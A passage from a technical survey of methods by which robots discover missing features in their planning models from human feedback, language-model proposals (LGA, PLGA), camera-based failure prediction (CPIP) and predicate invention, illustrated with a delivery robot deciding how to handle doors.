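2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, receives the task description and answers yes or no for each type of object and each colour.
3. An image editor keeps the relevant objects and blanks out everything else.

The robot then learns to imitate a person's demonstrations from the simplified images.

This search happens before the robot has made a mistake, and nothing in the person's behaviour triggers it. GPT-4 selects features rather than inventing them. In the simulated tasks, it chose from 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures that the simulator supplied. It contributed common sense about which of them mattered, for example that a pan, a bowl and a container can all hold water.

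Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of 18 people who selected features by hand. The robots performed about equally well with either set of features, but using GPT-4 saved the participants significant time. Both sets also worked better than imitation from full images when the robot had 10 to 50 demonstrations.

LGA also ran on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot learned two tasks, bringing fruit and throwing away drinks, from a single demonstration of each. Most failures occurred because the software found an object but couldn't describe it properly. Without a good description, the object is missing from the language model's input, so the model's knowledge of such objects doesn't help.

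LGA could give the delivery robot a better starting list of features. Given a description of a robot that can push but not pull, a language model might well suggest including the direction a door opens, but it would have little reason to suggest that this person refuses red doors because they lead to meeting rooms.

### Language models that explain a difference in behaviour

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, add a trigger that resembles an indiscriminate state. Their method, PLGA, compares pairs of demonstrations of the same task. It looks for a hidden preference if

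- the two paths differ by more than a threshold κ;
- LGA reduces both scenes to the same simplified description.

This means that the person behaved differently in two situations that the robot's model treats as identical, which is what happens at "closed door".

For example, someone guides a robot to a bin twice to throw away a can. The robot walks straight across a shirt on the floor in one demonstration but avoids a drill in the other. The task description mentions neither object. GPT-4 receives a list of the scenes' similarities and differences, and the fact that the person took different paths. It has to propose likely preferences, such as avoiding electronics, and give them confidence scores that add up to 1.

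PLGA uses the entropy of these scores to decide whether to ask the person. Entropy is low if one proposal stands out and high if several are about equally likely. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, so the robot would accept the top proposal if the scores were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but would ask the person if four proposals had equal scores. GPT-4 then uses the chosen preference to select features for the robot's model.

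A single pair of demonstrations is weak evidence, because even a careful person will sometimes respond differently at two identical doors. A method that reacts to every differing pair would search for an explanation each time. The threshold κ filters out small differences between paths, but not mistaken demonstrations.

GPT-4 also receives no description of how the paths differ. If the person goes near one object and avoids another, knowing that the paths differ doesn't reveal which object they avoided. Peng and colleagues propose adding details of the movement in future work.

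The published algorithm also doesn't test a proposal against the person's other demonstrations before it changes the robot's model. The confidence score comes from the same language model that made the proposal. If the person has an unusual reason, GPT-4 may give a high score to a more common but wrong one, so the robot won't ask them. Refinement from approvals requires a new feature to predict held-back answers, which could expose this mistake.

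### How well PLGA worked

The first experiment covered nine preferences that most people might share, such as avoiding a hot stove or picking a ripe tomato. For each preference, the robot learned from 20 simulated demonstrations, and the relevant property was present in half of them. PLGA tended to do better than both LGA and imitation from full images, but the difference was significant in only four of the nine cases. The researchers tested each robot on five new scenes, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

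GPT-4's scores had significantly higher entropy for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for shared ones. This is some evidence that the robot would ask at the right times, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 was confident and wrong.

In a study with 12 people, participants either described their preference in words or edited a list of relevant features. They found describing it significantly less mentally demanding, frustrating and effortful. Robots that used these descriptions also performed significantly better than ones that used LGA without human help. The researchers tested the robots on the features that the same participants had selected by hand, so the result also suggests that their descriptions matched their lists fairly well. But the participants had been given background stories, such as having guests for dinner, that supplied the preference to describe, and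 nobody had to explain something they had just done.

On a Spot robot, PLGA learned to avoid a laptop after a demonstration in which the person avoided a drill. A robot that compares only recorded categories couldn't generalize from one to the other, because "drill" and "laptop" would be separate values. Language supplies a broader feature, "electronics", that covers objects the robot has never seen.

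Both LGA and PLGA used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a newer language model would probably give better proposals. But the algorithm itself lacks a test against behaviour, and a better model would make that test less urgent but still necessary.

### Silent inference and asking

| Method | What starts the search | Source of the new feature | Extra work for the person | Test on held-back behaviour |
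|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement from approvals | Conflicting answers in one modelled state | Recorded but unused features | None | Yes |
| FERL | A correction with low β̂ | The person's movements | About ten traces | No |
| LGA | A new task description | GPT-4, from a list of objects and colours | A sentence | No |
| PLGA | Different behaviour in scenes that look the same to the model | GPT-4, or the person if GPT-4 is unsure | Sometimes a sentence | No |

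Refinement needs no extra work from the person, but each yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Even with ideally chosen doors, a robot would need at least 14 such answers to pick one feature out of 10,000 if the person is always right, and about 19 if the person is right 95% of the time. An explanation such as "I said no because it's a pull door" can identify the feature in one answer.

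Whether an explanation is worth the person's time depends on how long the robot would take to find the feature from feedback alone. With the costs from the earlier door example, a robot that doesn't know the opening direction has an average cost of 7 per door instead of 6. If it needs 20 doors to find the feature from feedback alone, the delay adds 20 to the total cost. If it instead asks for a reason the first time the person intervenes, on average at the second door, the delay adds only 2. The explanation adds another 10 if its cost to the person is the same as that of taking control, which brings the total to 12. Asking would have no advantage if the explanation had a cost of 18 or more.

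So asking helps only modestly when the feature is on the robot's list and varies often. If the feature isn't on the list, the robot never finds it through silent inference, and the extra burden continues at every door.

Asking could help most with rare dangers, such as the staircases behind 3% of closed doors, which never prompt the refinement method to search. A robot that asked "why not?" after the first refusal could learn about the staircases at once. If it asked after every refusal, it would ask about 30 times in 1,000 doors, though it could stop once its model predicted the refusals. An answer such as "sorry, I pressed the wrong button" would also help, by showing that the refusal did not come from a missing feature.

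The form of the question matters too. In *ALICE* (2020), a method for training image classifiers, experts explain the difference between two similar classes. For two kinds of gull, an expert might say that one has a black ring near the tip of its bill and the other has a red spot. The delivery robot could similarly ask, "Why did you approve the last door but not this one?" That question directs the person to the difference the robot needs, whereas "What do you care about?" could produce a long list.

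A robot can also combine asking with silent inference. If the person or language model proposes five features, the robot can test them on answers that were not used to make the proposals. To keep the overall risk of a chance match below 5% across the five tests, a single two-valued feature would have to match eight error-free answers perfectly. The earlier search through 20,875 sets required 20. Neither PLGA nor the published refinement algorithm combines the two steps in this way.

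### When people cannot give the real reason

FERL assumes that a person who has just corrected a robot knows which aspect of the task they wanted to change. That assumption seems safe when the robot is holding a cup over a laptop, but less so when a passenger takes over because the car "felt wrong". For example, a real driver as impatient as the simulated Rushed driver might take over and blame the car's poor judgement.

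Even people who know what they want may express it badly. Bobu and colleagues found that people tended to correct more than one feature by accident, so the robot had to estimate β̂ for each feature separately. People also often struggle to specify fully what they want with a few demonstrations in complex environments. To address this, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, aim to determine which features are relevant before the robot learns how to use them.

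A spoken reason can also be incomplete. The person might say they refuse pull doors but forget to mention that they also refuse heavy ones. The delivery robot could discover this from its log. If opening direction explained most of the refusals but the remaining ones were all at heavy doors, the robot should keep "pull" as a feature and continue searching for another. If the spoken reason didn't predict the person's answers at all, the robot shouldn't add it to its model.

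A log of a person's answers can't always show whether their explanation is correct. Someone may say they refuse red doors because red means danger, when the real reason is the meetings behind them. Both explanations fit every answer until the robot reaches a red door to a storeroom. The robot could ask about that door, and the answer would be more reliable than another general explanation because the person would only have to decide what the robot should do there.

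## Finding the missing distinction in camera images, 2021 to 2026

A person can tell the delivery robot that pull doors are the problem, but the robot still has to recognise a pull door. In the refinement experiments, the log already held a value such as "heavy" or "pull" for every door. A robot with only a camera must discover which difference between two images matters and then detect it at the next door.

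In July 2020, Basich and colleagues proposed replacing the GA²M behind their feedback profile with a convolutional neural network, which learns to detect patterns in images. They expected this to involve more noise and much more computation than using a short list of features.

Basich and colleagues did not carry out this plan in their next two papers on refinement, and by 2021 they no longer mentioned it. The 2021 paper did suggest that a high-quality sensor could give the feedback instead of a person, which matters for cameras because a sensor can label thousands of images without fatigue.

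### Why images do not fit the definitions

Replacing the GA²M with a network would not have been enough, because the refinement method looks for a single modelled state with conflicting answers. If each image is a state, states practically never repeat. A 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432 values, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. A robot that stops at the same door twice records two different images, because the light or its position has changed slightly. Each image then has only one answer, so the log contains no conflicts.

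A large network could even memorise the answer to every image in the log. It would then predict every answer confidently, so no state would count as indiscriminate, even if the network had learned nothing about doors. The robot would have to look for uncertainty in images it had held back from training.

Individual pixels are also poor candidates for a discriminator. A door handle appears in a different part of each image, so no single pixel represents it. Many pixels could also match the human's answers by chance. If each of the 262,144 pixels were independently on or off, about 512 would match ten evenly divided answers perfectly.

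To choose a route, the robot must also predict what the person will say at doors it cannot yet see. A network that estimates the probability of approval from an image helps only at the door in front of the camera, unless the robot stores the result on its map.

### Predicting failures from a camera image

In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), Rabiee, Basich and colleagues built a robot that stores such predictions on its map. Their method, CPIP, predicts where the robot will fail to get through. Basich and Rabiee were both students in a joint project of two universities, according to *Introspective Autonomy*, the University of Texas at Austin's overview of the project. But the two lines of work use "competence" differently. In a CAS, it means the least costly level of autonomy, whereas in CPIP, which chooses routes rather than levels of autonomy, it means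 the robot's chance of completing a stretch of route by itself.

An earlier system came closer to combining images with levels of autonomy. Rabiee and colleagues describe a robot by Gurău and colleagues (2018) that used images and its location to decide how autonomously to act at each moment. It did not plan a route around places where it expected trouble.

The robot in CPIP avoids obstacles by comparing the images from two cameras to estimate distances. The software treats anything more than 15 cm high, and lower than the top of the robot, as an obstacle. It makes mistakes with reflective surfaces and objects without visible texture. If it misses an obstacle, the robot may crash, and if it detects one that isn't there, the robot may get stuck.

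Introspective perception means that the robot learns to predict such mistakes in its own perception. CPIP uses these predictions in four steps:

1. A network examines patches of 70 × 70 pixels from the left camera's image and estimates the probability that the distance estimate there is wrong. It passes on every patch with a probability above 0.5.
2. A second network receives all of these patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out. It estimates the probability of each class of navigation failure.
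3. A third network examines the patches one at a time and looks for a possible cause of the failure. If it finds none, the robot sets the probability of that failure to zero.
4. The robot updates the failure probability for the stretch of route on its map and plans again.

The designers name only the classes of failure, which differ in severity, and don't have to list the causes. Rabiee and colleagues used two classes: catastrophic failures, such as a collision, and failures the robot can recover from with help, such as getting stuck behind an imaginary obstacle.

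### Two sources of labels

Rabiee and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn to predict navigation failures directly from whole images, because serious failures are too rare to provide enough examples. CPIP therefore divides the problem in two:

P(failure | image) = Σ P(failure | φ) × P(φ | image).

Here φ stands for the visual features that predict errors in perception, and the sum covers their possible values. (For continuous features it is an integral.)

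The network in the first step learns from a separate depth camera, which measures distances directly and shows where the ordinary cameras were wrong, so the network needs no human labels. An image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 49 patches that don't overlap, so a robot that kept one image per second would collect 176,400 labelled patches in an hour. The depth camera is needed only for training.

The other two networks learn from interventions that a person makes when the robot fails. For each intervention, the software labels the suspicious patches from a fixed period before the failure. This also allows for late signals, one of the timing problems in the driving studies.

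The delivery robot could also learn about approvals in two stages, but only if a sensor could label the person's reasons. If someone let the robot push every door, it could discover which ones open. But no sensor could label a door as leading to a meeting room without information from a map or a person.

### From a prediction to a route

CPIP represents a building as a network of places and connections. Each connection has a travel time and a probability of failure. When the robot receives new evidence about a connection, it updates this probability with

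new log-odds = log-odds from the evidence + old log-odds − initial log-odds,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The evidence can be a camera image or an intervention, to which the designers assign a fixed probability.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 1% probability of failure to every corridor, and an image of one corridor suggests 30%. The estimate for that corridor rises to 30%. If a second image also suggests 30%, the result is

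−0.85 − 0.85 + 4.60 = 2.90,

which corresponds to a probability of about 95%. Two moderate warnings produce near certainty because each is far above the initial 1%. This is correct if the images are independent pieces of evidence, but two images of the same glass panel may mislead the network in the same way.

The robot then uses this probability to choose a route. Suppose the corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 90 seconds, and recovering from a failure takes another 240 seconds. If the probability of failure is 1%, the corridor takes about 62 seconds on average. At 30%, it takes 132 seconds on average, so the robot takes the detour. The detour is faster on average whenever the probability of failure exceeds 12.5%.

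A false alarm can last a long time. If the robot avoids a corridor because of a reflection, it never finds out that it could have driven through. The same thing happens when a CAS hands over control at every door of a certain kind and stops receiving answers there.

### How well CPIP worked

Rabiee and colleagues trained the system in some environments and tested it in others, using a photorealistic driving simulator and a four-wheeled Husky robot. The Husky drove through a 60 m² maze and covered more than 1.5 km around a whole floor of a building.

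They compared CPIP with a robot that counted past failures on each connection. That robot has to fail at a place before it learns to avoid it, and what it learns doesn't transfer to another building. The table combines both classes of failure.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with CPIP | Completed with failure counts | Failures avoided with CPIP | Failures avoided with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
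| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In the simulation, CPIP reduced failures from 17 to 3, or by 82%. The tests on the physical robot also favored CPIP, but they were small. Even if both methods were equally reliable, all three incomplete maze tasks would occur with the same method about one time in five.

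In the simulation, CPIP's completed trips took about as long as those of a planner that knew the true failure probabilities in advance, so it did not achieve this by taking long detours. It lost time mainly when the robot entered an unfamiliar area, detected a problem and had to turn back. The largest difference in speed was in the maze, where the robot using failure counts took 22% longer than the fully informed planner and CPIP took 4% longer.

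In a separate test of CPIP's predictions, the simulated car drove along every connection in the test environment 50 times. CPIP predicted both kinds of failure correctly more than 70% of the time. Most of its mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples. The planner avoided a larger share of failures than CPIP predicted correctly, probably because the robot could combine several images of the same place and remembered failures it had experienced.

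The result most relevant to the 2020 proposal is a comparison between CPIP and an ordinary image classifier. Rabiee and colleagues used the same simulation data to train a convolutional network to predict failures from whole images. This network performed about as well as CPIP in the training environment, but CPIP was clearly better in a new one.

A network that learned approvals from whole images could have the same weakness. It might recognise a particular hallway where the person always refuses, but learn nothing about the door. The refinement method's validation step might not reveal this, because a random quarter of the log comes from the same hallways as the rest. To test for it, the robot would need to hold back all the answers from one building.

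### A risk estimate instead of a feature

CPIP does not need a list of features. Rabiee and colleagues present this as an advantage over the basic CAS, which needs people to choose features that might be related to failures. Their robot can also avoid a danger in a building where it has not yet failed.

But the planner receives only a number for each connection, with no indication of whether the problem is a glass wall or an unusual floor. It can't treat the two differently unless they belong to different classes of failure. The third network does mark the part of the image that seems responsible, which a person could inspect. The planning model gains no new feature, though, so the robot can't use what it found to explain a person's answers.

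The way CPIP divides the problem also limits what it can detect. A pull door may have enough visible texture for the cameras to estimate its distance correctly. The first network then passes on no patches, the third finds no possible cause, and the probability of failure stays at zero, so the robot would plan to push a door it cannot open that way. Designers can add networks for other kinds of perception error, but failing to open a pull door need not involve a perception error.

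The delivery robot could still use a risk estimate as another inactive feature, with values such as "low" and "high". If the estimate predicted the person's refusals, refinement could add it to the planning model. This would work for a person who refuses when the robot is likely to crash, but not for someone who refuses red doors, because colour doesn't affect the chance of a crash.

Later work has applied similar estimates to a robot's immediate movements, as Rabiee and colleagues had suggested for further research. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a vehicle that estimates from a camera image where its perception model is unreliable. In one version, the planner rules out paths near unreliable regions and chooses the best remaining path. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away. Turning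 away may be sensible in front of an unfamiliar obstacle, but a delivery robot that did so at every pull door would never learn that someone was willing to open it.

### Inventing a new symbol

Predicate invention can give the planner a feature it can reuse. A predicate is a statement about objects that is either true or false, such as "this door is closed". Many planners describe each of the robot's skills with an operator, which lists the predicates that must be true beforehand (preconditions) and those that the skill changes (effects). The operator for pushing a door might have the precondition "the door is closed" and the effect "the door is open".

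A robot can detect that a predicate may be missing when its planner represents two situations identically but a skill succeeds in one and fails in the other. This is the same idea as splitting a state when its outcomes differ, except that a model that understands both images and language can propose the new feature, so it doesn't have to be on a list.

For the delivery robot, one cycle could work as follows:

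1. The robot pushes two doors. One opens and the other doesn't, although its planner describes both only as "closed".
2. A model compares the images and proposes the predicate "the door has a flat push plate".
3. The model evaluates this statement for the images from all earlier attempts, including doors that had no part in the proposal.
4. The robot checks whether the statement is true where pushing worked and false where it failed.
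5. If so, it adds the statement to the preconditions of pushing and plans again.

At the next door, the model evaluates the predicate from a new image before the robot decides what to do. The robot could also store the result on its map and use it to plan later routes. A person who reads the predicate can object if it makes no sense.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a system of this kind that works with images and uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate and evaluate predicates. In each run, the system collects its own data, invents predicates and learns a planning model. The experiments covered six scenes across a simulated domain and two physical robot platforms. They tested whether the resulting models could solve new problems and work in other environments, and how much experience the robot needed.

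The system starts without any predicates, which makes its problem harder than the delivery robot's. Related methods by Liang and colleagues and by Athalye and colleagues start with help such as predefined predicates, incomplete operators or training tasks, so *SkillWrapper* does not compare its results with theirs directly. Its closest baseline is an adapted version of Athalye and colleagues' method. A CAS already has a working planner that lacks only a few distinctions, so methods that complete existing operators may suit it better.

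Predicate invention also needs examples of skills succeeding and failing, but a robot that asks first never tries the doors it is refused. The robot could instead look for pairs of doors, one approved and one refused, and a model might then propose "the door is red" as the reason for the refusal. A single pair would be weak evidence, as with the language-guided methods, so the robot should test each proposal on answers it has held back.

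Some reasons for a person's feedback don't appear in an image. A closed door can look the same whether a corridor or a staircase lies behind it. The robot then couldn't predict refusals at staircases from the image, but it could from a floor plan.

### When the robot misreads a door

A named feature in a log is normally correct, but a predicate that a model evaluates from an image can be wrong. *SkillWrapper* includes separate tests of how accurately the model classifies predicates, some with unfamiliar objects, different lighting and different camera angles. In a CAS, such errors make the person's feedback look inconsistent.

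Suppose half of the closed doors are push doors, and the person answers correctly 95% of the time. The model classifies a share r of each type of door correctly. Among the doors it classifies as push doors, the person approves a share of

0.95r + 0.05(1 − r).

| Doors classified correctly | Approval rate at "push" doors | Indiscriminate with δ = 0.06? | Indiscriminate with δ = 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
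| 80% | 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 0.86 | Yes | No |
| 95% | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| 99% | 0.94 | No, but only just | No |

With δ = 0.06, the model has to classify about 98.9% of doors correctly before the state stops counting as indiscriminate. At 90% accuracy, the new predicate would still raise the Matthews coefficient from 0 to about 0.72, so it would easily pass the validation test. The robot would add the right feature and then keep searching for another, because the remaining conflict would look like a sign that one is still missing.

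A designer could allow for this by choosing a larger δ, but the robot would then miss some real distinctions. The robot could also examine each door several times. If the model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five images is right about 99.1% of the time. The model will often make the same error on five images taken from the same angle in the same light, so the robot would have to move between images.

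Errors also accumulate when a plan depends on many predicates. If a planner describes a situation with ten predicates and each is correct 97% of the time, the whole description is correct only about 74% of the time, assuming independent errors. This is a reason to keep the robot's list of predicates short, even if it could plan fast enough with a longer one.

### When the robot is unsure of its state

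Instead of forcing each image into "push" or "pull", a robot can use a partially observable model and keep a belief about the door, which it updates after each observation:

new belief in s ∝ P(observation | s) × belief in s before the observation.

If the robot has just acted, the belief on the right already includes the action's likely effects. A related mixed-observability model treats some features as known and others as uncertain. For example, the delivery robot might know its exact location but be unsure how a door opens.

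Basich and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a robot that has only a belief about its state can't tell which state a person's answer refers to. Suppose it sees a door in poor light and gives "push door" a probability of 0.7. The person refuses. If the robot records this as a refusal at a push door, it will often be wrong. Over many such doors, the approval rate for "push door" would be 0.68, even though the person is right 95% of the time and the model contains every relevant feature.

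The robot can sometimes separate the two types without ever being certain about a single door. Suppose it also has answers from doors where it gave "push door" a probability of only 0.3, and the person approved 32% of those. If x is the true approval rate at push doors and y the rate at pull doors, then

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.68 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.32.

The solution is x = 0.95 and y = 0.05, which are the person's actual rates. This method requires the robot's probabilities to be accurate and the person to see the door better than the robot does. It also requires more answers, because chance error in the difference between the two observed rates becomes 2.5 times as large in the difference between x and y.

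The costs from the earlier door example also show why Basich and colleagues found competence hard to define for a belief. The least costly level is l3 at a push door and l0 at a pull door, but at a belief of 0.7, supervision has an expected cost of

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5,

compared with 11 for human control. If the robot asks once and hands over control after a refusal, a person who makes no mistakes brings the expected cost to 7.2. So if l3 is not permitted, supervision is the best choice for this belief, although it is the best level for neither type of door. One can call l2 the robot's competence here, but the result then depends on how well the robot sees and will change if someone turns on the light.

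Basich and colleagues wanted the model to stay sensitive to risk if it was extended to beliefs, and a simple average might not preserve that. If there is a 3% chance of a staircase behind the door, averaging can favour acting alone unless the designer sets a very high penalty for a fall.

A robot that is unsure of its state also can't be sure what its autonomy profile allows. A cautious designer could let the robot use a level of autonomy only if the profile permits it in every state with more than a negligible probability. But if the cutoff for "negligible" is very low, the robot would need an extremely clear view before it could open any door alone.

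*An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends the CAS to partially observable settings. Other work instead uses human input to reduce the robot's uncertainty about its state. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* treats a suggested action as an independent observation and uses it to update the robot's belief. The robot uses its own policy to estimate which actions someone would suggest in each state.

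The same approach could work with refusals. If the robot gives "push door" a probability of 0.7 and knows that the person approves 95% of push doors and 5% of pull doors, a refusal changes its belief to

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11.

The person has in effect told the robot that this is probably a pull door. The robot can hand over control at once instead of repeating its request.

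This works only if the robot's model already contains the person's reason. Suppose the door is red and opens with a push, and the person refuses because of the meeting behind it. A robot that doesn't use colour in planning will conclude that it misjudged how the door opens. Even if it saw the door clearly and was 99% sure that it was a push door, two refusals would lower that probability to about 21%, provided it treats them as independent. The robot would miss the evidence that its model lacks a feature.

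The robot can detect this mistake by watching what happens next. If the person takes control and pushes the door open, it was a push door, and the robot still has two refusals to explain. The robot should therefore log the original image and the answer along with its revised belief. Otherwise, it loses the evidence for the missing feature as soon as it finds another explanation.
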